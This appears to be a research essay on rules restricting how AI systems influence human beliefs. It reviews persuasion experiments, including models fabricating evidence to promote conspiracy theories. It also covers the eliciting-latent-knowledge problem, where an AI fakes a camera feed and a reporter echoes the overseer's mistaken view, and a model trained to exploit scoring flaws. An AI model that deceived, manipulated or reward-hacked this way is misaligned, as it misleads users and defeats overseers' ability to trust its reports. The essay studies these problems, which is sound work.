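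Contested questions are a bigger problem for the rule. Suppose the traveller asks her assistant whether the valley should build a tunnel under the pass. Someone could later check parts of the answer, such as what the tunnel would cost. But whether the money would be better spent on a hospital depends on what people care about, so there is no *y* to score her against. The designer could let the rule lapse for such questions, but then the AI would be free to push any view. Or the rule could forbid any change of belief that nobody can certify, and the assistant would have to keep quiet about most of politics, ethics and religion. Armstrong thinks people make this harder by calling both kinds of claim "truths", and he would separate "sex before marriage is a sin" from "sex can lead to pregnancy". That helps with clear cases, but people arguing about a tunnel usually mix the two in the same sentence.

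A narrow version of the truth-only rule would cover only claims that people can soon check, such as opening hours, tomorrow's weather or whether a piece of software runs. It would be useful because it would catch ordinary lies and penalise an AI for leaving people confidently wrong. But it would give the assistant no guidance on whether the traveller's friend is happy, since nobody can look that up and the friend herself may not be sure.

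## Do experiments show that accurate facts and persuasion come apart?

Since 2024, researchers have had AI systems talk with tens of thousands of people about subjects on which people are often wrong or divided, and have measured how much their beliefs changed. These experiments give a rough idea of what a ban on changing beliefs would block, although none was designed to test such a ban. One also comes fairly close to testing a truth-only rule.

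### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it, give their evidence, and rate their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then exchanged messages with the language model GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. For a randomly chosen group, the model argued against the theory, starting from the evidence they had given. The other participants discussed a neutral topic with it.

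In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The drop had not measurably faded two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

Under the ban, an assistant could offer roughly the control conversation, so the ban would have blocked roughly the difference between the groups. Immediately after the first experiment, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory rated it below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out that nearly three-quarters of those who had discussed their theory still leaned towards believing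 it. He added that the longings that drew people to such theories remain.

The study's data had errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The paper and its analysis code had applied different screening criteria, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The result looks solid, though the point estimates above come from the original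 analysis.

### What did the persuading?

*Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people which suggests that the model persuaded them with facts rather than charm or persistence. The experiment varied the conversation in eight ways, and the effect disappeared only when the model was told to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. The conversations still persuaded people when the researchers announced that the AI aimed to change their minds, and when the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade anyone.

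In that last version, the model only informed people, and they still changed their minds, as we would expect if the argument against the ban is right. This result is hard to reconcile with the instruction in OpenAI's 2024 guidelines to "inform, not influence".

The effect also doesn't seem to depend on deference to a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which reports a preregistered experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also work when people think the AI is human.

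However, the way facts are delivered matters. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, one just after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and one after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about these events took part. Some discussed their theory with an AI, some read a sheet of 15 facts with citations, and some talked to an AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

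Discussing the theory lowered belief by about 7 points compared with talking about pets, and by about 6 compared with reading the fact sheet, so the fact sheet alone lowered belief by only about a point. Unlike a fact sheet, a conversation can respond to a person's particular reason for believing a theory. So a designer who tried to limit an AI's influence by letting it only hand out standard fact sheets would lose most of the benefit.

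### Does it matter whether the facts are true?

The evidence on political persuasion is less reassuring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues. They then compared participants' agreement with the stance to that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. They also varied the models' instructions.

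The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people's views by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of all the claims to be accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong.

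The errors may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. Across all the data, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product, which makes sense if a model that has to make many claims runs out of good ones. The fabrication test is weak evidence, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

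*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main contests, each persuader argued for one of ten UK policy stances, while the comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI systems moved people by 13.9 points, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, including four world champions, and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public.

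The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It then did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool built around the AI. The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. But across the human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

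The participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of their partner's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked to a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were. The researchers don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a long conversation might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, in which case they are responding to the quantity of information without necessarily taking much of it in.

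As with the tunnel question, a truth-only rule could cover only the individual claims in these conversations. That might not limit a persuader much, since both sides of most policy debates can cite plenty of true facts.

### What happens when the AI has to argue honestly for something false?

A false conspiracy theory should be harder to support with true facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true. The table shows how far belief moved on the same 0-to-100 scale and what share of the AI's main factual claims were false.

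| AI system | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | False claims | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed (1,092 people) | 12.1 | 11.8% | 13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o (814 people) | 12.9 | 4.5% | 11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments (818 people) | 11.0 | 4.0% | 4.6 | 5.9% |

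In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. The standard model promoted false beliefs as readily as the altered one, so OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. In the third experiment, telling the AI to be accurate reduced misleading persuasion by about three-fifths for the standard model and two-thirds for the altered one. The instruction had no statistically clear effect on how well the AI corrected false beliefs.

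Part of the reduction came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85% to produce the overall average rise of 4.6. On that rough calculation, a little over half of the reduction came from the model making a weaker case and the rest from it failing to make the case at all. Costello and colleagues attribute more of the reduction to the second cause.

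The accuracy instruction is weaker than a truth-only rule because it applies to what the AI says, not to what the person ends up believing. A truth-only rule would also have forbidden nearly all of the remaining 4.6-point rise in belief. Under the accuracy instruction, the model could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as the prosecutor did with his investigation. Costello and colleagues call this paltering and point out that it is hard to catch by checking claims one at a time. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as usual.

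A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied when told to promote a theory, and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. Between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. When GPT-5.2 was told to promote the theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. People who talked to GPT-5.2 believed the theory 14 points less afterward.

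GPT-5.2's results are close to what a truth-only rule requires. But they depend on GPT-5.2 correctly identifying which theories are false, which is fairly easy with chemtrails. The earlier samples included so few true theories that these experiments can't show whether such a model would also argue people out of a true conspiracy theory.

### How would the ban have compared?

The experiments with standard GPT-4o allow a rough comparison. A ban on belief change would have prevented both the 11.9-point rise in false belief and the 12.9-point correction. The accuracy instruction prevented about 7 points of the rise and still left an 11-point correction.

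Which policy works best depends on how often the AI tries to mislead people. Suppose someone rates a false theory at 55 out of 100, about the average starting point in the first of these experiments, and we treat that rating as a probability. Their Brier score, where lower is better, starts at 0.30, and the ban would keep it there. With no rule, a correction improves the score to 0.18 and a misleading conversation worsens it to 0.45. With the accuracy instruction, the score is 0.19 after a correction and 0.35 after a misleading conversation.

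So the ban would do better than no rule if more than about 46% of these conversations were attempts to mislead, but better than the accuracy instruction only if more than about 68% were. These figures are only a guide because they apply average shifts to a single imaginary person. The experiments also had no control group that talked about an unrelated topic, although earlier work of this kind found almost no change in such groups.

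The comparison also leaves out corrections. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, then had an AI correct its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began at 49% confidence that the government was spreading chemtrails to control behaviour. GPT-4o's invented evidence raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%. A strict ban on changing beliefs would forbid an AI from making that correction, even if another AI had made the false claims.

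### Did people understand more or act differently?

Most of these results are changes in a rating, which can improve without the person understanding the subject any better. Someone might drop a conspiracy theory because they saw why the evidence for it was weak, or because the AI sounded fluent and confident. Armstrong's proposed exam, with unpredictable questions about the subject, would distinguish these cases better. People's own impressions aren't an adequate test. In the first experiment with false theories, participants said that the AI promoting the theory gave them more new information than the AI arguing against it, and they rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more in both directions, which suggests that at least some of the change came from deference.

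The studies also differ in how long the changes lasted. The fall in conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study hadn't faded after two months. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the study that tested debaters, a follow-up in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The debaters and other human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Changes in beliefs about whether something happened may last longer than changes in opinions about policy, but the studies also used different people and models.

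Few of the experiments measured behaviour. In their fourth experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post about the theory they discussed with an AI and say how likely they would be to share it. Talking to an AI that argued against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. Talking to an AI that argued for it raised that share by at most 9 points, and the increase could have been due to chance. With three of the four models, the two kinds of conversation changed belief by similar amounts, so belief ratings alone would have poorly predicted what people were willing to say in public.

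Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what donations achieve, gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another pound and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect from either conversation.

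## Can the rule allow only more accurate estimates of what people care about?

The traveller wants her friend to be happy. A rule that allows only more accurate estimates can't guide what an AI tells her about her friend's happiness, because nobody can look up the right answer.

The accurate-estimate rule doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. It lets the AI move a person's estimate of a latent variable only toward the AI's own best estimate. If the AI thinks the friend is probably miserable, it may tell the traveller so, but it may not say that all is well. The rule thus requires a kind of honesty about the things people value.

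### What do people's values refer to?

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that what people value depends mostly on latent variables in their own world models. Write *X* for those variables, *U*(*X*) for how good things are by the person's own standards, and *o* for what she has observed. An ideal reasoner would pick the action *a* that gives

$$\max_a \; E\bigl[\,U(X) \mid o, a\,\bigr],$$

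where *E* is an average taken with her own probabilities. She has to act on this estimate because she can't see *X*. But she doesn't want a high estimate for its own sake. An AI could raise the traveller's estimate by forging cheerful messages from her friend, and she would be no better off by her own standards.

So the AI should care about *X* itself. But *X* is part of her world model and may not match anything outside it. The essay gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do for this person.

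The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what it means for them to correspond. Watching what people choose doesn't settle this. For example, someone may care whether a person who vanished ten years ago is living happily, but if they can never find out or do anything about it, none of their choices will show how much they care. There is still some hope of solving the problem. The idea of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even an alien would probably notice that examining one tree tells you something about the others.

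### The diamond and the faked camera feed

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, then carries out the plan whose predicted footage people like best. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a fake picture could therefore get as good a rating as one that stops the thief.

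The AI could hardly have predicted the fake picture without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting the AI to report such things.

Suppose the owner looks at the faked feed and puts the probability that her diamond is in the vault at 0.95, while the AI puts it at 0.02. Suppose also that she believes what the AI tells her and couldn't get the diamond back if it were gone. The table shows what happens if the AI says nothing, sends her more fake footage or tells her the diamond is probably gone. The numbers are illustrative.

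| What the AI does | Her estimate | The AI's estimate | Squared gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Sends more fake footage | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Tells her | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

If the AI's objective is to raise her estimate, it should send more fake footage. If its objective is to keep the diamond safe, it has no reason to prefer any of these actions, because the diamond is gone whatever it tells her. It would have a reason to tell her about the loss if she could help recover the diamond, and a reason to keep quiet if she would get in the way. The AI is required to tell her only if its objective is to close the gap between her estimate and its own.

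That objective is stronger than the accurate-estimate rule, which only restricts the direction in which her estimate may move, so an AI could comply with it by staying silent. But closing the gap can't be the whole objective, because an AI that stole the diamond could get a perfect score by confessing. The designer would also have to include the objective of keeping the diamond safe.

### How would anyone know the AI's estimate?

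To compare the two estimates, somebody has to find out the AI's estimate. The AI may have no variable for "the diamond is in the vault". In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in categories like "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". To answer honestly, the AI would have to find the diamond's coordinates and check which category they fall into.

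The designers might therefore train a second component, a reporter, to read the AI's internal calculations and answer questions in ordinary language. They could train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it would answer honestly in harder ones. But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. An honest translator converts the AI's picture of the world into the owner's terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude using only the AI's plan and the predicted footage. When the feed is fake, the translator answers 0.02 and the simulator answers 0.95.

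The translator and the simulator both give the right answers in training, because people can tell what happened in the training cases. If people sometimes get those cases wrong, training favours the simulator. For example, if human raters mislabel 10 cases out of 10,000, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches 9,990.

A human simulator would defeat the accurate-estimate rule without anyone noticing. It would report the owner's opinion as the AI's, so the measured gap between the two opinions would be zero and the AI would appear to have nothing to tell her.

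Christiano and colleagues consider many other ways to train the translator, and look for a case in which each would fail. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the footage. The labels would contain facts that the observer had missed. But a translator could still do well in training by imitating a person who checks for every trick that a human might think of. Such a translator would miss a theft that relied on physics nobody knows.

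People could label harder cases if AI assistants first taught them more about the world. But training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training one to explain it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. People would then always lag behind the AI they were supposed to check.

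The designers could also penalise complicated reporters, since translating a few concepts seems simpler than simulating a whole person. But translation gets more complicated as the AI's world model grows, while simulating the person does not. Or they could reward reporters for answering before the AI has finished predicting the footage, because an honest reporter can answer as soon as the AI has worked out that the diamond is gone. This fails if the thief fakes the feed first and decides later whether to steal. The AI can then predict that the owner will believe her diamond is safe before it can predict whether the diamond will be stolen, so a reporter that simulates the owner can answer sooner than an honest one.

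A more promising idea is to compare the reporter's answers across cases. If two thefts are almost identical but only one is visible on camera, and the reporter mentions only that one, it is probably simulating a person. A bad reporter might learn to give consistent answers, but Christiano and colleagues weren't sure this would always be easier than answering truthfully.

All these failures are worst cases, and real systems may be easier to deal with. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%. He and his colleagues at ARC, a research centre, hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have either made significant progress towards one or clearly understood why the problem was hard. A reviewer later wrote under ARC's announcement that, as far as they knew, the problem was still open.

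### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the worry about human simulators into a theorem. They represent the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, in which a variable can be latent for one party and observable for another. An answer about a variable *Y* is truthful if it gives the actual value of *Y*. It is honest if it gives a value *y* that the AI considers at least as likely as any other:

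$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every } y',$$

where *P*ₐ stands for the AI's own probabilities and *o* is now what the AI observes.

A training strategy consists of a score that depends only on what the developers can observe, a way of collecting training data, and an algorithm that turns the data into a trained AI. An AI is robustly capable on a set of situations if it gets the best possible expected score in every one of them.

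The theorem concerns an evaluator who never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some situation outside it. It assumes the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable AIs, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. Such a strategy may produce an AI that says what the evaluator would believe, rather than an honest one.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with that of giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so an AI that pursues the evaluator's answer gets a perfect score. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce that AI. When the AI later meets a situation that would fool the evaluator, it gives the evaluator's wrong answer even if it knows that answer is wrong.

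The problem is worse if the evaluator also makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues show that every robustly capable AI will then be dishonest. For example, an evaluator who always mistook a certain kind of glass for diamond would train the AI to call that glass diamond. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the AI can't learn when to copy them.

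The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce a dishonest AI, but not how likely this is. The result depends mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem wouldn't apply to a method known to favour honest translators. The abstract describes the result as a limit on any feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour, which is a little too broad because such training could still happen to favour honesty.

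Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The AI therefore doesn't have to translate coordinates into "in the vault", so they show that honesty is hard to guarantee even without a translation problem. For the result about predictable mistakes, they also assume that the AI's answer can't affect anything else that its score depends on, which rules out an evaluator whom the AI could persuade.

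An honest AI, by their definition, gives only its best guess. It would say "gone" whether it thought the chance that the diamond was in the vault was 0.02 or 0.49. The accurate-estimate rule requires the AI to give the probability itself, which is more than the theorem requires.

Recent experiments suggest that training can do better than these worst cases. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to give a language model a second, honest persona that reports on its hidden behaviour. In a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit made-up flaws in a scoring system, the honest persona detected this behaviour with 96% accuracy. In many cases it also listed the tricks when the researchers gave it an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, which its training hadn't covered. The researchers acknowledge that the persona probably relied partly on shortcuts,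 because another model had written the training data. They could also check its reports against behaviour they knew had been trained in, but the owner of the diamond has no known answers to check against.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it each time how good the evaluator is. In use, the model would answer as if to an ideal evaluator. The owner could then get a true answer about her diamond. But the model might instead learn to answer as if to a more careful person looking at the same fake footage.

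### What if the AI has no such variable?

The owner and the AI at least agree that diamonds exist. Christiano and colleagues also consider an AI that knows about viruses, working with people who think flu is caused by miasma, a kind of bad air. If ten people fell ill after a party, the researchers would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests, the AI should say that there was no miasma, even though people might infer that there was. But the researchers wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of a training method, because the idea is too vague to give clear answers.

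Such cases are harder to set aside under the accurate-estimate rule. Suppose a woman wants to keep miasma out of her house and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that some has got in. The AI's estimate might be 0.9 if "miasma" means whatever makes people in the same house fall ill together, but about zero if it means a poisonous vapour. So the rule would let it either frighten or reassure her, depending on how the AI translated "miasma".

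The most useful thing to tell her is that a virus causes flu and people catch it from each other. This replaces miasma with something else more than it makes her estimate of miasma more accurate. Instead of wanting the bad air kept out, she now wants infected visitors to stay away. Perhaps she only ever cared about her family's health and has lost nothing. But somebody who cares about ghosts for their own sake has no obvious substitute. A rule about changing existing estimates would either forbid this kind of learning, which is often the most important kind, or fail to regulate it.

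*The Pointers Problem* describes the same dilemma from the AI's side. If the AI uses the woman's world model, it will make bad predictions and might air the bedrooms when it should isolate the patient. If it uses its own model, that model may not contain the thing she values.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) offers a formal way to carry values from one world model to another. Write *O*₀ for the possible states in the old model, *O*₁ for those in the new one, and *U* for a function that scores the old states. The method looks for a function *φ* that matches each new state *s* with an old one, and then scores the new state by

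$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U\bigl(\varphi(s)\bigr).$$

It chooses *φ* so that the two models make similar predictions about what the agent will observe. This might match miasma with infection, since both predict that people in the same house will start coughing. But some *φ* will fit best even if they all fit badly, and a good fit doesn't show that the person would accept the substitute.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to be functions of another's, so translation is possible. The result still holds if the conditions are only approximately true, which real cases would need. However, it assumes the agents already make the same predictions about what they will observe. The woman and the AI make different predictions about who will fall ill next, which is why she needs its help.

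Even ordinary concepts have unclear boundaries. A commenter under ARC's announcement objected that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people think about diamonds, so an AI under pressure to find odd cases would find them. Christiano and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking why something looks the same. If someone secretly swaps a chair for another chosen to look identical, people can argue about what makes something the same chair, but the claim that it looks the same because nothing happened to it is plainly false.

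### Which estimates should the AI correct?

Suppose the translation works perfectly. The diamond's owner has opinions about thousands of latent variables, from her guard's loyalty to what her neighbours think of her, and the AI disagrees with many of them. The rule doesn't specify which disagreements it should mention. An AI with an agenda could make only the corrections that served it, just as a persuader can choose which truths to tell.

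The AI could start with whatever matters most to the owner, but it would first have to learn what that is. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows someone pictures from different worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country, but the pictures seldom show it. The person gives low ranks only to worlds where they see mass graves, so the AI concludes that they prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Similarly, an AI that judged by the owner's reactions might conclude that she would rather not hear about missing diamonds.

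Like the truth-only rule, this one lets the AI spread its mistakes. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their correct report and rules out a good goal. He is honest but wrong. Similarly, if the diamond is safe and the AI got its 0.02 by misreading a sensor, the rule still lets it move the owner's estimate from 0.95 to 0.02.

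If she had held the diamond an hour earlier, the AI should change its own belief, but the rule covers only changes to hers. Everyone who relied on the same AI might make the same mistake, and then they couldn't discover it by comparing their beliefs.

Friedl and colleagues prove that an AI's honest answers will also be true if it is capable enough and its observations settle the question. This is reassuring for questions about diamonds, but less so for whether the traveller's friend is happy, because even an unlimited number of messages and smiles may not settle that.

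### Averaging over the pasts a person might have had

An AI could also leave all of someone's estimates accurate and still change what she wants. This matters to Christiano and colleagues because they hope to guide powerful AI by the judgment of people's future selves. Each version of a person would pass the decision to a slightly later and wiser one, so anyone who could influence the later versions would control the result.

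Honest answers to simple questions wouldn't always expose the influence. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain make him say "seven". Christiano and colleagues would accept an AI that attributed his answer to chance, because people have no better explanation of how anyone picks a random number. But the same machines might gradually change Bob's values, and that could look like chance too.

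They propose to deal with subtle manipulation without detecting it. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. But before she watched the advertisement, she would have been just as willing to watch many others, and almost none would have led her to this conclusion.

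So the AI should judge an outcome by averaging over the pasts that she would have found equally acceptable in advance. In a simple version with *n* such pasts, the score of an outcome *x* is

$$\bar{S}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{w} S_w(x),$$

where *S*_w(*x*) is the rating that she would give *x* after living through the past *w*. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements. After the marketer's, she would rate a future full of paperclips at 100, and after any other she would rate it at −10. The average is −9.89, so the AI shouldn't help to bring that future about, even though the woman who actually exists would be delighted.

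The proposal relies on manipulation being rare unless someone aims for it. A comparison with the null policy instead relies on the default outcome being acceptable, even though the marketer might succeed by default.

But a rare good influence could be outvoted too. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a sound argument that would convince the woman that her business harms people. The 999 versions of her who never heard it would outvote the one who did. Even if she prefers pasts in which she hears sound arguments, she can't use that preference to decide which pasts are more acceptable. She can't tell which conversations contain such arguments until she has heard and understood them, and the marketer's advertisement seemed acceptable too.

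Christiano and colleagues call the proposal their best guess and discuss several other difficulties. One is that to protect someone from the marketer, the AI has to consider which other advertisements the marketer could have chosen. But it may know that a clever marketer exists without being able to work out any of the alternatives. They hope the reasoning that lets the AI predict the marketer's effect will also let it predict what would otherwise have happened, but they aren't sure. Even an AI that honestly reported everything it knew might not be able to answer questions about how other people could have acted.

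The AI might also manipulate people to make itself look successful. If its job is to earn money for its owner in a competitive market, it may find it easier to make her future self pleased with poor results than to earn it. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have a person from a different possible future judge the results, so that the AI wouldn't raise its score by pleasing the people who live with those results. But the judge might not want the same things as those people.

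Averaging can also give the wrong answer when normal conditions are rare among those the AI considers. Suppose that small changes to the air would leave people feeling fine but slowly drive them mad. Most of the atmospheres the AI could imagine would have this effect, so most versions of a person would end up mad, and the average would reflect their opinions. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would let the AI depart from the average in favour of the conditions most like those people are adapted to. The AI would then need to know which changes in conditions matter, or be cautious about all of them. Talking to an AI every day is a large change in how people form their opinions, so a cautious AI might decide that the safest past is one in which it said very little.

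## Can the rule judge how the AI influences people instead of whether it does?

A designer could accept that a useful AI changes minds and regulate how it does so. One rule could require the AI to inform people without aiming at a particular conclusion. Another could require it to use evidence and argument, and to avoid pressure and concealment. A third could require it to leave people with beliefs and choices that they would endorse after looking into the matter properly. All three rules seem to let the assistant tell the traveller that the pass is closed.

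### Informing without aiming at a conclusion

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe how to train an AI that may affect people's opinions but gains nothing by doing so. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. To reward an AI for giving people the right politics, designers would have to rank political views, which may be unethical.

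The method uses diagrams in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An AI making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly proves that, under its definition of intention, an AI can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a chain runs through that outcome. So an AI whose score doesn't depend on people's opinions may still change them, but not intentionally under that definition.

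People will react to what the AI does, so designers can't remove these arrows from the world, but they can leave them out when they calculate the score. Write *a* for the AI's action, *ā* for a default action such as saying nothing, and *Z* for the person's state of mind, with a subscript for the action that produced it. An ordinary AI maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ). Farquhar and colleagues' AI instead picks the action that gives

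$$\max_a \; U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

The AI gets credit for whatever its action achieves by routes other than changing the person's mind, but the calculation treats the person's mind as if the AI had taken the default action.

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot can barge them into a river. With an ordinary score, the robot barges them in. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the score is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the robot does, so barging gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path. The robot also has no reason to undo changes, whereas Harms's formula could reward an AI for making people unlearn what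 it had taught them.

Suppose the pass is closed and the assistant's ordinary score measures how well the trip turns out for the traveller. If the assistant says nothing, she drives without knowing the pass is closed.

| What the assistant says | What she does | Ordinary score | Score that ignores effects through her mind | The same, plus 1 for a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drives | −20 | −20 | −20 |
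| "Closed" | Takes the train | 2 | −20 | −19 |
| "Open" | Drives | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| An invented story about an avalanche | Takes the train | 2 | −20 | −20 |

The ordinary score rates the invented avalanche as highly as the truth. If the score ignores effects through her mind, the assistant has no reason to invent the avalanche, but it also has no reason to tell her anything, since an answer can only help her through her mind. The designers therefore have to reward the answer itself, as in the last column. The assistant then says "closed" and she takes the train, but it would also have told her the truth if that had sent her over the pass.

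This improves on the ban because it distinguishes changing her belief from trying to change it. But an AI with no incentive to change her belief can still change it. Farquhar and colleagues also tried their method on a simulated recommender system, which earned a reward whenever a user clicked on an article. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The method slowed this drift in their tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

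So the method is safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart easily if you press the right spots but that you could safely use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others push them in many directions. But they have no general way to prove stability, and they describe a case in which the content that most interests a user would also radicalise them. A system that picked interesting content would then radicalise the user without any incentive to do so.

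The designers must also choose the default. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which Krueger co-wrote, points out that this choice can conceal a value judgment. Without a recommender, users might drift left or right, or become more polarised. "Without a recommender" could also mean several things: random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

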